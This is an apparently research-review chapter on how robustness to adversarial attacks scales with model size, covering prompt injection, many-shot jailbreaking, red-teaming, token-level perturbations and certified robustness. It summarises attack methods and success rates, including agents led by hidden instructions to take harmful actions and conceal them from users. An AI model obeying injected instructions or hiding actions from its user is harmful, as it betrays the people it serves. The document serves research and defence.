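Most of the attacks on the Pythia and Qwen2.5 classifiers added tokens that mean nothing to a reader. An attacker can also add meaningful text, such as a sentence in a spam email telling the filter to label the email legitimate. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material that a model should treat only as data. A small classifier that cannot follow instructions will process the sentence as ordinary text, but a larger model may follow it. If the capability explanation is right, such attacks will work better as models grow, unless training teaches the models to ignore injected instructions.

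### A command to copy, not obey

The best-known evidence comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. It drew 99 entries, of which 11 won prizes (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023, *Inverse Scaling*). One winning task has 1,000 prompts, each with an instruction to repeat or capitalise some sentences without following any instructions in them. Each prompt includes several correct examples and ends with a sentence containing a command, such as a request to translate a word, which the model should repeat or capitalise rather than follow.

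The score is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct continuation. A loss of 0 means a probability of 100%, 0.7 means about 50%, and 2.3 means about 10%.

The smallest models had a high loss because they could not do the copying task. Loss fell as training compute approached 10²¹ operations, enough to train a model with about half a billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. Beyond that point, loss rose again in every model family. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that models first become able to continue the pattern in the examples and later to follow the embedded command.

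Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the same task on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which used over four times as much training compute as any model in the contest. They also tried adding a complete solved example to the prompt, in which the embedded command had been copied correctly. The probabilities below are calculated from their rounded losses.

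| PaLM parameters | Training compute (10²¹ operations) | Loss | Probability of correct text | Loss with a solved prompt | Probability with a solved prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.24 | 0.3 | 74% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 8 billion | 37 | 1.8 | 17% | 0.8 | 45% |
| 62 billion | 290 | 2.2 | 11% | 1.2 | 30% |
| 540 billion | 2,530 | 1.7 | 18% | 0.4 | 67% |

Without the solved prompt, the largest model did slightly better than the two middle ones, but Wei and colleagues still class the result as inverse scaling. With the solved prompt, the largest model's recovery was much clearer. The smallest model still did best in both cases, but it was trained on 40 billion tokens and the other three on 780 billion, so size wasn't the only difference between them.

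The scores also don't measure how often a model obeyed the command. A low probability for the correct text could mean that the model assigned a higher probability to some third response. McKenzie and colleagues also note that a rising loss may partly reflect growing confidence in answers that were already wrong.

McKenzie and colleagues expected this weakness to keep growing with scale, because language models receive instructions and data as one stream of text. They suggested marking instructions and data differently during training. They obtained GPT-4 results for five of the prize tasks, but not for this one.

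### Learning from an attacker's examples

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. An attacker can exploit this ability, called in-context learning, by supplying many examples of the behaviour they want. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports tests with up to 256 examples. Beyond a certain number, the attack became steadily more effective as examples were added, following the same kind of curve as the improvement on harmless tasks.

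In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills the prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful requests. Larger models often needed fewer examples before they produced harmful answers themselves. Anthropic suggests this is because larger models tend to be better at in-context learning, the same ability that makes them useful. Fine-tuning a model to refuse such prompts only increased the number of examples an attacker needed. Checking and modifying the prompt before the model received it worked better, in one case reducing the attack success rate from 61% to 2%.

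*Bigger Is Safer* reported the opposite trend, with larger models harder to mislead, when some of the examples in a prompt had wrong labels. The two findings may be compatible. A capable model can work out the real task from the correctly labeled examples, but a long and consistent set of bad examples has no correct ones to learn from.

### Correlations across chat models

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, say that more pretraining compute has brought little or no robustness without adversarial training. As one example, they cite a negative correlation reported by Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) in *Safetywashing*. Ren, Basart and colleagues compared benchmark scores across 26 chat models and had compute estimates for 21.

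The table gives the rank correlations between robustness and compute or ability, where 100% would mean that the models rank in the same order on both. The first three rows are older tests of text classification and reasoning. The last three are attempts to get past a chat model's safety training.

| Test | Correlation with training compute | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 86.1% | 81.5% |
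| AdvGLUE | 69.2% | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | 48.5% | 45.8% |
| Human-written attacks | −15.2% | −31.4% |
| TAP, in which a language model writes the attacks | −22.5% | −42.8% |
| GCG | −9.2% | −28.4% |

The negative correlations with compute are weak. With 21 unrelated models, chance alone would typically produce correlations of about 22% in either direction, and Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. The models also came from different developers, with different safety training. The correlations suggest that more compute did not reliably help, but they are weaker evidence that it did harm.

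The positive correlations are also hard to interpret. General ability correlated 61.7% with scores on the unattacked versions of the AdvGLUE tasks, almost the same as with scores on the attacked versions, so AdvGLUE seems to measure mainly how well a model does the task.

Ren and colleagues found a negative correlation in image models too. Across 63 adversarially trained ImageNet models, the correlation between clean accuracy and robustness to PGD attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255 was −41.8%. Tang and colleagues' results for ViT-B/16 suggest that this may be because the models were trained with different perturbation budgets.

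### Size with and without safety training

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 paid workers make 38,961 attempts on Anthropic models with 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. They tested four versions at each size:

- a plain language model, given one example conversation
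- the same model, given 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation
- a version that wrote 16 replies and showed the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful
- a version trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that the scoring model rates highly

Only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew. The other three types showed no trend with size. The type that filtered its replies was the hardest to attack overall, often because it gave evasive answers.

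Even the RLHF trend depends on the measure. It appeared when the scoring model judged the conversations, but RLHF had trained the models to get high scores from that kind of model. The workers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with model size. Larger RLHF models were also trained with larger scoring models, so the quality of their safety training may have increased too.

Training can also make a model more vulnerable. On the embedded-command task, the highest losses among large models came from Anthropic's RLHF models and an OpenAI family fine-tuned on highly rated replies. McKenzie and colleagues think better instruction-following may be the reason. RLHF thus seems to have helped Anthropic's larger models resist harmful requests without teaching them to ignore commands in text they were supposed to copy. The embedded-command result is less certain because the prompts did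 not use the conversation format the RLHF models were trained on.

*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) helps to separate size from ability by comparing three Llama chat models, one with 8 billion parameters and two with 70 billion. Before any training against prompt injection, the newer 70-billion-parameter model was the best at following instructions and the easiest to inject on every benchmark. Size can't explain why it was easier to inject than the older model, which has the same number of parameters. Defensive fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate for all three.

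Howe and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 chat models refused harmful requests more reliably under attack, which fits the same pattern. Scale appears to help when developers train a model to resist the attack it faces, and can hurt when they train it only to be more responsive.

### Meaningless strings and persuasion

Gleave suggested that scale may affect two kinds of attack differently. A meaningless string of tokens exploits a flaw in how a model represents text, so better representations and enough adversarial training should defeat it. Social engineering, such as role-play, gives a model a reason to act or a character to play. Gleave thought these attacks might work better on more capable models, which pick up more spurious correlations from their training data.

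This was a conjecture offered in answer to a question, but some evidence supports its second half. Ganguli and colleagues found in informal tests that they could exploit an RLHF model's helpfulness by asking it to play a malevolent character. They did not measure whether this worked better on larger models.

*The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) provides more direct evidence from tests of language models that sort search results by relevance. Larger models were usually easier to mislead with instructions hidden in a document. In the Gemma-3 family, the attack success rate rose fairly steadily with size. The trend was much less regular in Qwen3, and in one test attacks on its smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, succeeded 99.9% of the time, more often than on any larger version. One of the two kinds of injected instruction worked better on larger models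 in both families, while the other did so consistently only in Gemma-3.

*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) also found no simple size trend. Among Qwen2.5 models that could do the ordinary task at least 90% of the time, the injection success rate rose to 47.0% at 7 billion parameters and fell to 42.5% at 14 billion. The largest model ran with weights stored at reduced precision, which may have affected the result. Llama-3.1-8B did the ordinary task about as well, but its injection success rate was only 27.1%. The gap between it and either of these Qwen2.5 models is much larger than the gap between the two.

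A small model can also have a low attack success rate because it can't read the input well enough to follow any instructions, including the user's. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested instructions hidden in web pages and found that models often failed before producing any usable output, especially when they received a page's raw code. Injections worked more often when the page had been reduced to plain text, which was easier to process, particularly for weaker models.

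### Words inside a picture

An ordinary image classifier has no direct counterpart to this weakness, because it can only choose among fixed labels and isn't trained to follow written instructions. CLIP, which learns from captioned pictures, is closer to having one. Printing the word "truck" in large letters across a photograph of a cat could make CLIP more likely to choose the wrong label, and a model that reads better might be more affected.

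The usual pixel budgets largely exclude this attack, because clearly legible writing normally changes pixel values by much more than 8/255. Image studies therefore mostly measure robustness to changes that can mislead a model without being understood, while language model studies often allow attacks that depend on understanding. The constraint and capability explanations overlap here because the threat model determines whether an attacker can use what a larger model has learned.

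Models that read screenshots and act on them face written instructions in pictures. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which eight of the 41 scenarios involved operating a computer through screenshots. The scenarios were not designed to compare models of different sizes, so they show that this route of attack exists but not how its effectiveness changes with model size.

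### Frontier models in 2026

Across the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the model both take a harmful action and hide it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness.

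Anthropic used a later set of attacks from the same organisers for the Claude Opus 5 system card, its July 2026 report on the model's abilities and safety tests. The first column of figures below gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The others give the share of individual attempts that succeeded in three further tests. All the models used extended reasoning and had no additional safeguards.

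| Model | Any of 15 attempts | Coding | Computer use | Web browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |

The models rank differently on different tests. Mythos 5 completed more of the card's legitimate cybersecurity tasks than Sonnet 5, but browsing attacks succeeded about 32 times as often against Mythos 5. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no browsing attack succeeded against either model.

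OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models showed the opposite pattern on the 15-attempt test. Attackers succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, the most capable version, compared with 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. Anthropic tested these models through their public services, which may have included extra safeguards. OpenAI says its newer GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than Sol.

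The number of attempts matters as much as the choice of model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100 on an older benchmark from Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time, so some targets must have been much harder to attack than others. The setting matters too. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 produced no successes in a coding test, but had a 78.6% chance of producing at least one when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards.

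*INFUSE* (2026), an independent benchmark of 19 models, found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average, as judged by another language model. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was only 3.2% because a spending limit cut its runs short.

In these evaluations, some recent models resist injected instructions much better than their predecessors. For example, the success rate of browsing attacks fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5. The comparisons don't hold training constant, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from size. The differences between tests suggest that much of it came from training against particular kinds of attack.

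## What counts as a small change to a text

Image studies mostly limit how much an attacker can change the pixels. Text studies use at least five kinds of limit, which differ in how well they keep the right answer the same and in whether a reader would notice the change.

| What the attacker may do | Does the right answer stay the same? | Would a reader notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a few characters | Usually, but one letter turns "now" into "not" | Typos, yes; invisible characters, no |
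| Swap words for listed synonyms | Only if each synonym fits the sentence | Sometimes |
| Swap words for others with nearby embeddings | No, because even opposites can have similar embeddings | Often |
| Make any change that keeps the text fluent | No, because deleting "not" can leave a fluent sentence | Less often |
| Add a fixed number of freely chosen tokens | Only if the task ensures it | Almost always |

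Adding an invisible character is the closest match to a faint change in pixels, because the text looks the same and keeps its meaning. Adding freely chosen tokens, as Howe and colleagues did in their main attacks, is the furthest from it. Ten such tokens at the end of a film review could reverse the reviewer's verdict.

Researchers often combine limits. Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, required every altered text x′ to stay close to the original x in two ways:

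$$\|v - v'\|_2 \le \gamma_1 \qquad\qquad |\log P(x') - \log P(x)| \le \gamma_2$$

v and v′ are the average word embeddings of the two texts, so the first limit concerns meaning. The researchers chose embeddings that place synonyms close together, not merely related words. P is the probability that a language model assigns to a text, so the second limit concerns fluency. If γ₂ were 2, with natural logarithms, the altered text could be at most about 7.4 times more or less probable than the original.

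Within these limits, replacing about 10% of the words cut one neural spam filter's accuracy from 99.1% to 39.8%, while random changes left it at 98.6%. In one message, "application" became "petition" and "accepted" became "recognized", and the filter's prediction changed from certainly spam to not spam with 89% confidence. Paid workers classified the original and altered texts about equally well and gave them similar scores for writing quality. Limits on text can therefore preserve the right answer fairly well, but people need to check the altered texts to confirm this.

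### How many texts each limit allows

Suppose an attacker may swap exactly two words in a 20-word sentence, and each word has five synonyms. There are 190 ways to choose the two positions and 25 ways to fill them:

$$\binom{20}{2} \times 5^2 = 190 \times 25 = 4{,}750$$

The same kind of calculation gives the size of other permitted sets.

| Permitted change | Calculation | Number of candidates |
|---|---|---|
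| 2 words of 20, five synonyms each | 190 × 5² | 4,750 |
| 20 words of 200, five synonyms each | 1.6 × 10²⁷ × 5²⁰ | about 10⁴¹ |
| 10 free tokens, vocabulary of 50,000 | 50,000¹⁰ | about 10⁴⁷ |
| CIFAR-10 image, within 8/255 | 17³⁰⁷² | about 10³⁷⁸⁰ |

The last row allows 17 options for each of the 3,072 pixel values, although values near 0 or 255 have fewer.

A researcher can run the classifier on all 4,750 sentences, which takes fewer forward passes than a 64-round GCG attack. If the classifier labels them all correctly, no attack within that limit can succeed. The other sets are far too large to check this way. At a billion texts per second, checking every choice of ten free tokens would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years.

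The number of candidates is a poor measure of how hard it is to find a good attack. The image set is by far the largest, yet PGD searches it well by moving in small steps. The synonym set is easy to search but may contain no adversarial examples, which may be why Ebrahimi and colleagues' word swaps rarely worked. A low success rate with ten free tokens is more ambiguous, because the search may have missed attacks that exist.

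### How a typo changes the tokens

Most language models divide text into tokens with byte-pair encoding, which Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Broken Tokens?* The developer starts with a vocabulary of single bytes, each roughly equivalent to one English letter, and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large body of text into a new token. To encode a new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order.

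Suppose a tokenizer has learned three merges: "i" and "l" into "il", then "il" and "m" into "ilm", then "f" and "ilm" into "film".

| Text | Starting pieces | Final tokens | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| film | f, i, l, m | film | 1 |
| flim | f, l, i, m | f, l, i, m | 4 |
| film, with an invisible character after the "i" | f, i, (invisible), l, m | f, i, (invisible), l, m | 5 |

The typo puts the "l" before the "i", so the first merge and the two that depend on it do not apply. The invisible character blocks the same merges because it separates the two letters. A reader sees the same word in the first and third rows, but the model receives two sequences with no token in common.

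Real tokenizers behave similarly. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026), Tao, Friedland and Kong tested five families of tokenizer and found that changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting a whole word altered only 1.0 to 1.7. Changing the capitalization can also alter the tokens. In an example from *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), odd capitals turned a nine-token sentence into 13 tokens. Only four of the original tokens remained, and two of those were punctuation marks.

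Counting changed tokens therefore makes a typo look like a larger change than a missing word, although the missing word usually changes the meaning more. Tao and colleagues also found that, for the same number of changed tokens, a word edit moved a model's internal representation about three times as far as a character edit.

The intermediate pieces stay in the vocabulary, so the same string can have several valid token sequences. In the toy example, "film" could be "film", "f" and "ilm", "f" and "il" and "m", or four single letters. The tokenizer always produces the first. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives a real example from Llama 3, whose tokenizer splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", although "peng" and "uin" are also in its vocabulary. A string of n characters has n − 1 possible split points, so it has up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ token sequences, or 512 for a ten-letter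 word. The true number is smaller because every piece must be in the vocabulary, but it still grows exponentially with length.

### Word swaps and model size

*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tests word swaps on models from three families, fine-tuned on five classification tasks. Its white-box attack uses the gradient to find influential words, then discards replacements whose embeddings point in too different a direction from the original word's. It picks the remaining word that moves the text furthest along the gradient, and repeats.

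The table gives attack success rates for the smallest and largest models in two of the families.

| Task | T5, 60 million | T5, 11 billion | OPT, 125 million | OPT, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 84.9% | 66.0% | 23.0% | 15.0% |
| Sentiment of single sentences | 73.0% | 76.7% | 15.9% | 18.5% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 95.9% | 92.0% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Topic of news articles | 58.1% | 15.3% | 25.9% | 18.1% |
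| Category of encyclopaedia entries | 59.5% | 11.1% | 27.9% | 20.2% |

Larger models were more robust on four of the five tasks in both families, but robustness did not improve steadily with size. On single sentences, the rate for OPT fell to 10.4% at 6.7 billion parameters and then rose to 18.5% at 13 billion. The third family, Llama, showed little difference between 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

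Two of the figures for the largest T5 model are doubtful. A second table in the paper lists 47.5% for this model on film reviews and the 66.0% for a version trained to follow instructions, so the two rows may be swapped in one of the tables. On news topics, the published accuracies before and after the attack imply a rate of about 8%, not 15.3%. Both corrections would strengthen the trend towards robustness.

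The quality of the search also affected the results. Yang and colleagues replaced the written answers of some OPT models with a classification layer, which they think made the best direction of attack easier to find. The attack success rate on film reviews rose from 23.0% to 31.5% for the smallest model but only from 15.0% to 16.4% for the largest, so it fell much more steeply with model size than before. This fits the search explanation, although the new layer may also have changed how robust the models were.

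Yang and colleagues filtered word swaps by embedding distance and did not report a human check, so some of their successful attacks may not be adversarial examples. In the published examples, "messed up" became "eventhough up" in one review, and "pickles" became "marinated". In the task of comparing two sentences, "motorists" became "chauffeurs" and "travel" became "tours". A model that decides these sentences differ in meaning may well be right.

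### Typos, invisible characters and byte-level models

Most evidence on typos comes from natural or random errors rather than errors an attacker chose to fool the model, so it measures average robustness better than worst-case robustness.

To isolate the effect of the tokenizer, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, trained 14 language models that differed only in their tokenizer, with about 1 billion parameters each. They asked the models simple multiple-choice questions, such as what the capital of France is. Native speakers of five languages altered the questions with typos, invisible characters, look-alike letters and other everyday variations. On average, the models lost 24% of their original accuracy.

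The ByT5 tokenizer treats every byte as a token, so a typo changes only the bytes it touches. The model using it lost 4% of its accuracy on English spelling and grammar errors, compared with an average of 11%, and its accuracy rose in one test with invisible characters. Over all the changes, however, it lost 22%, only slightly less than average. ByT5 also needs far more tokens for the same text, which makes a model slower to run. The model using TokenMonster, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and limits how many ways it can encode the same word, did best overall, with a 17% loss.

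Tao and colleagues found a larger benefit from reading single characters. They trained four models the same way to compare sentences, then randomly replaced 10% of the characters. The character-level model kept 70% of its original score, while three models with ordinary tokenizers kept 49% to 55%. When the researchers deleted words instead, all four kept 85% to 90%.

Model size made less difference. Models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, all with the same tokenizer and training data, lost 26%, 26% and 22% of their accuracy on the *TokSuite* questions. Much larger commercial and open models did only modestly better. Tao and colleagues compared 18 language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. In their fitted curves, larger models' predictions shifted less under heavy word deletion, but there was no clear relation between model size and the shift caused by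 random character changes.

Older studies also disagree about whether larger models are more robust. *Tokenization Falling Short* (Chai, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports that more parameters reduce sensitivity to typos but do not remove it. *PromptRobust* (2023) reports no clear correlation between size and robustness to altered prompts, and suggests that differences in fine-tuning may explain some of the variation.

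### The same text in different tokens

Odd token splits make an unusually clean test because they change neither the text nor the right answer. Researchers can also vary how far the split is from the standard one. When Geh and colleagues did this with 15 harmless questions and three models of 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, accuracy fell smoothly as the distance grew.

Zheng and colleagues tested three chat models of similar size on 20 benchmarks. With randomly chosen splits, Qwen2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its original performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1%. The models ranked in the same order for accuracy on normal text. Models that had not yet learned to follow instructions produced garbled answers, and most of the improvement came in the first stage of instruction training. The developers did not intend to train for this robustness, so training can affect robustness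 even when it involves no attacks.

*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) extended the test to 27 languages and compared three sizes of Qwen3. The table shows the share of accuracy each model lost under random splits.

| Task | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage | 14.6% | 12.0% | 10.8% |
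| School mathematics | 21.1% | 19.9% | 16.2% |

Losses fell as models grew on both tasks, and also fell from 8 billion to 14 billion parameters on two multiple-choice tests. The smallest model's scores on those two tests mean little because it often failed to follow the instructions. But model family mattered more than size. Over six tasks, Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.8% of its accuracy, about twice the 11.4% lost by Qwen3-8B.

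Testing a model on random token splits greatly understates the worst case. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026), Steger, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters on questions about the letters in words. It answered 94% of them correctly with standard tokens and about 64% with random splits. When the researchers searched for the most damaging splits, accuracy fell to 6.1%. After fine-tuning on varied splits, the same model scored 69.6% under that attack. Nobody appears to have repeated this worst-case test across a wide range of model sizes.

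The sender of an email cannot normally use this attack, because the filter's tokenizer determines how the text is split. The attacks on embeddings have the same limitation.

### What researchers can guarantee

If a classifier correctly labels the original sentence, all 100 single swaps and all 4,750 two-word swaps, this proves that it resists up to two swaps from those lists. Such a guarantee is called certified robustness, and it covers every permitted attack, including ones nobody has thought of. For larger sets, researchers can use randomised smoothing, which runs a model on many randomly altered copies of an input and averages the results.

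Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, cite a version by Ye and colleagues that uses random synonyms. Their own versions alter any token. In the simplest, each token has a probability β of disappearing behind a mask. If p is the detector's average score on masked copies of the original text, and p′ is its average score after an attacker has replaced d tokens, then

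$$p' \ge p - (1 - \beta^d)$$

With probability βᵈ, the masks cover every token that the attacker changed. The masked copies of the original and the attacked text are then identical, so the attack has no effect. Otherwise, the formula uses the worst case, in which the attack reduces the score to zero.

This guarantee is weak. With β = 0.1 and two changed tokens, masks cover both only 1% of the time, so even a perfect score of 1 could fall to 0.01. Chen and colleagues still obtain a guarantee because their detector, which looks for harmful requests, flags any text with an average score of at least 0.000046. For a text with a perfect score, the guarantee then holds for up to four changed tokens, since 0.1⁴ is above the threshold and 0.1⁵ is below it. When they raised the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5 in a smaller test, the average guarantee fell to zero. They chose the low threshold using ordinary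 requests but did not separately measure how often it would flag harmless text.

Testing used 50 requests, with a million altered copies of each. A version that substitutes random tokens instead of masks, with GPT-4o as the detector, gave an average guarantee of 2.02 tokens. In a second test, padding was attached to each request, everything after its first ten tokens was protected, and β was raised to 0.25. Llama-3-8B then had an average guarantee of 6.41 tokens. This guarantee applies to substitutions within the padded text, so it doesn't cover an attacker who adds an ending of any length.

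The researchers judged that changing about three tokens was enough to remove a request's harmful meaning, and a correct detector should then change its answer. By that judgment, a correct detector's guarantee on the original requests could average at most 2.12 tokens, only slightly more than the 2.02 they achieved.

Repeating each request five times raised this limit to 14.6 tokens, because an attacker would have to alter every copy. The masking guarantee for Llama-3-8B rose only to 6.84, close to the formula's maximum of seven at β = 0.25. Chen and colleagues suggest that better guarantees will need a distance based on meaning, since a count of changed tokens gives a comma the same weight as the word "not".

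## Input dimension: the theory and a test inside language models

An attacker who can change every value in a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers to adjust, while the classifier chooses among only ten labels. According to the dimension explanation, this imbalance makes the classifier vulnerable, because some combination of small changes to so many numbers will nearly always produce a wrong label. The argument began with linear models. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025) later tested a version of it by attacking a language model through both its activations and its tokens.

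### Small changes across many inputs

Take a linear model like the earlier six-pixel classifier, but with any number of inputs. If x is the input, w the list of weights and δ the attacker's change, the new output is

$$w\cdot(x+\delta) = w\cdot x + w\cdot\delta$$

As before, the attacker does best by moving every value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Each input then adds ε times the size of its weight:

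$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} w\cdot\delta \;=\; \varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i| \;=\; \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

Here d is the number of input values, and ‖w‖₁ is the l1 norm of the weights, the sum of their absolute values. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that if the weights have average magnitude m, the largest change in the output is εmd, which grows with d even though the limit ε on the change to each input value stays the same. They argued that neural networks behave enough like linear models to have the same weakness.

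This version overstates the growth, because weights are usually smaller when there are more inputs. Developers normally start training with random weights of size about 1/√d, which keeps the output on a similar scale as d grows. With m = 1/√d, the largest change is ε√d.

Suppose every weight is either +1/√d or −1/√d, chosen at random, and pixel values run from 0 to 1. The typical size of the output is then at most about 1. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 can move the output by 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 image and by 12.2, seven times as much, for a 224 × 224 image, which has 150,528 values.

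### The square-root result for deep networks

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, proved that the same square root appears in deep networks before training. For a small budget, an l-infinity attack raises the loss by about ε times the l1 norm of the loss gradient, so the gradient takes the place of the weights. Their theorem gives

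$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1 \;\propto\; \sqrt{d}$$

for almost any arrangement of layers. It rests on these assumptions:

- Each unit passes on positive signals and replaces negative ones with zero, which blocks about half of its inputs regardless of the weights.
- The units form layers, and no path through the network visits a layer twice.
- The weights average zero, and their variance is 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit.
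- Weights in different layers are independent, and weights feeding the same unit are uncorrelated.
- Every input value has a similar pattern of connections to the output.

The theorem's conditions on weights hold at standard initialization, but training breaks them. The theorem also excludes residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. WideResNets and vision transformers have such connections, so the theorem does not directly cover the most robust image models.

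To test whether the pattern holds after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels wide to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds inputs but no information. They trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at every image size. The gradient's l1 norm still grew in line with √d, about eightfold from the smallest images to the largest, and vulnerability rose with it. Accuracy on clean images stayed the same.

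This extra vulnerability was avoidable, but ordinary training did not find a classifier that avoided it. Doubling an image's width and height turns each pixel into four copies. A linear classifier could give each copy a quarter of the original weight, which would leave its output and l1 norm unchanged and make it no more vulnerable than before. Standard random initialization only halves the weights, so the l1 norm doubles.

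PGD training did much better. As the researchers increased the training budget, vulnerability depended less on image size until the link disappeared. Most of this improvement came with almost no loss of accuracy, although accuracy began to fall around the point where the link disappeared. The test attacks were extremely weak, at 0.08% of the pixel range, or about a fifth of one step in an 8-bit image.

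Extra pixels can also help when they contain real detail. In a second experiment on about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 classes, PGD training balanced accuracy and robustness better on images 256 pixels wide than on shrunken copies.

### The law of robustness

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' theorem has no term for model size. Bubeck and Sellke related model size to robustness in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). Fitting n data points usually takes about n parameters, just as solving n equations takes n unknowns. They proved that fitting n noisy points smoothly in d dimensions takes about n × d parameters.

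They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, L, which is the most that a function's output can change per unit of l2 distance between inputs. When L is small, a small change to the input cannot change the output much. For a model with p parameters that fits its training data so closely that it has fitted some of the noise in the labels, the law is roughly

$$L \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

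This leaves out logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how much of the noise the model has fitted.

The proof compares two quantities. In a high-dimensional space, a smooth function has nearly the same value on most inputs, so it's a poor match for labels that vary at random. The chance that one particular function, chosen in advance, fits n random labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most about

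$$e^{\,p\,-\,nd/L^2}$$

This is negligible unless p is at least about nd/L², and rearranging that condition gives the law.

The claim about smooth functions depends on an assumption called isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) states it as follows, for any bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L, any distance t and a constant c:

$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f(x)|\ge t\big)\;\le\; 2\exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\Big)$$

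Inputs drawn uniformly from a high-dimensional sphere or from a high-dimensional Gaussian satisfy isoperimetry. According to *The Price of Robustness* (2026), isoperimetry gives a stronger bound than a standard inequality when L is below about √(d/c).

The law also requires that the labels be noisy and that the weights not be extremely large. Bubeck and Sellke showed that without the limit on weights, the law can fail once a network has three layers. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses the two-layer case, which they had left open.

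CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. The table gives the lower limit on L for three model sizes.

| Parameters | Lower limit on L |
|---|---|
| 1.5 million | about 10 |
| 15 million | about 3.2 |
| 154 million | about 1 |

Multiplying the number of parameters by ten lowers the minimum steepness by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The law therefore predicts that size helps, because a small model that fits the data this closely has to be steep somewhere. For data like these, roughly nd parameters are also enough for a smooth fit, because a model could store every training image with its label and place a narrow, smooth bump around each one.

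Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with Mądry and colleagues' results on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. If d is the full 784 pixels, the law predicts that nd, or 47 million, parameters are needed. Digits vary in far fewer than 784 ways, and with an effective dimension of 15 to 150 the law predicts roughly 1 million to 10 million.

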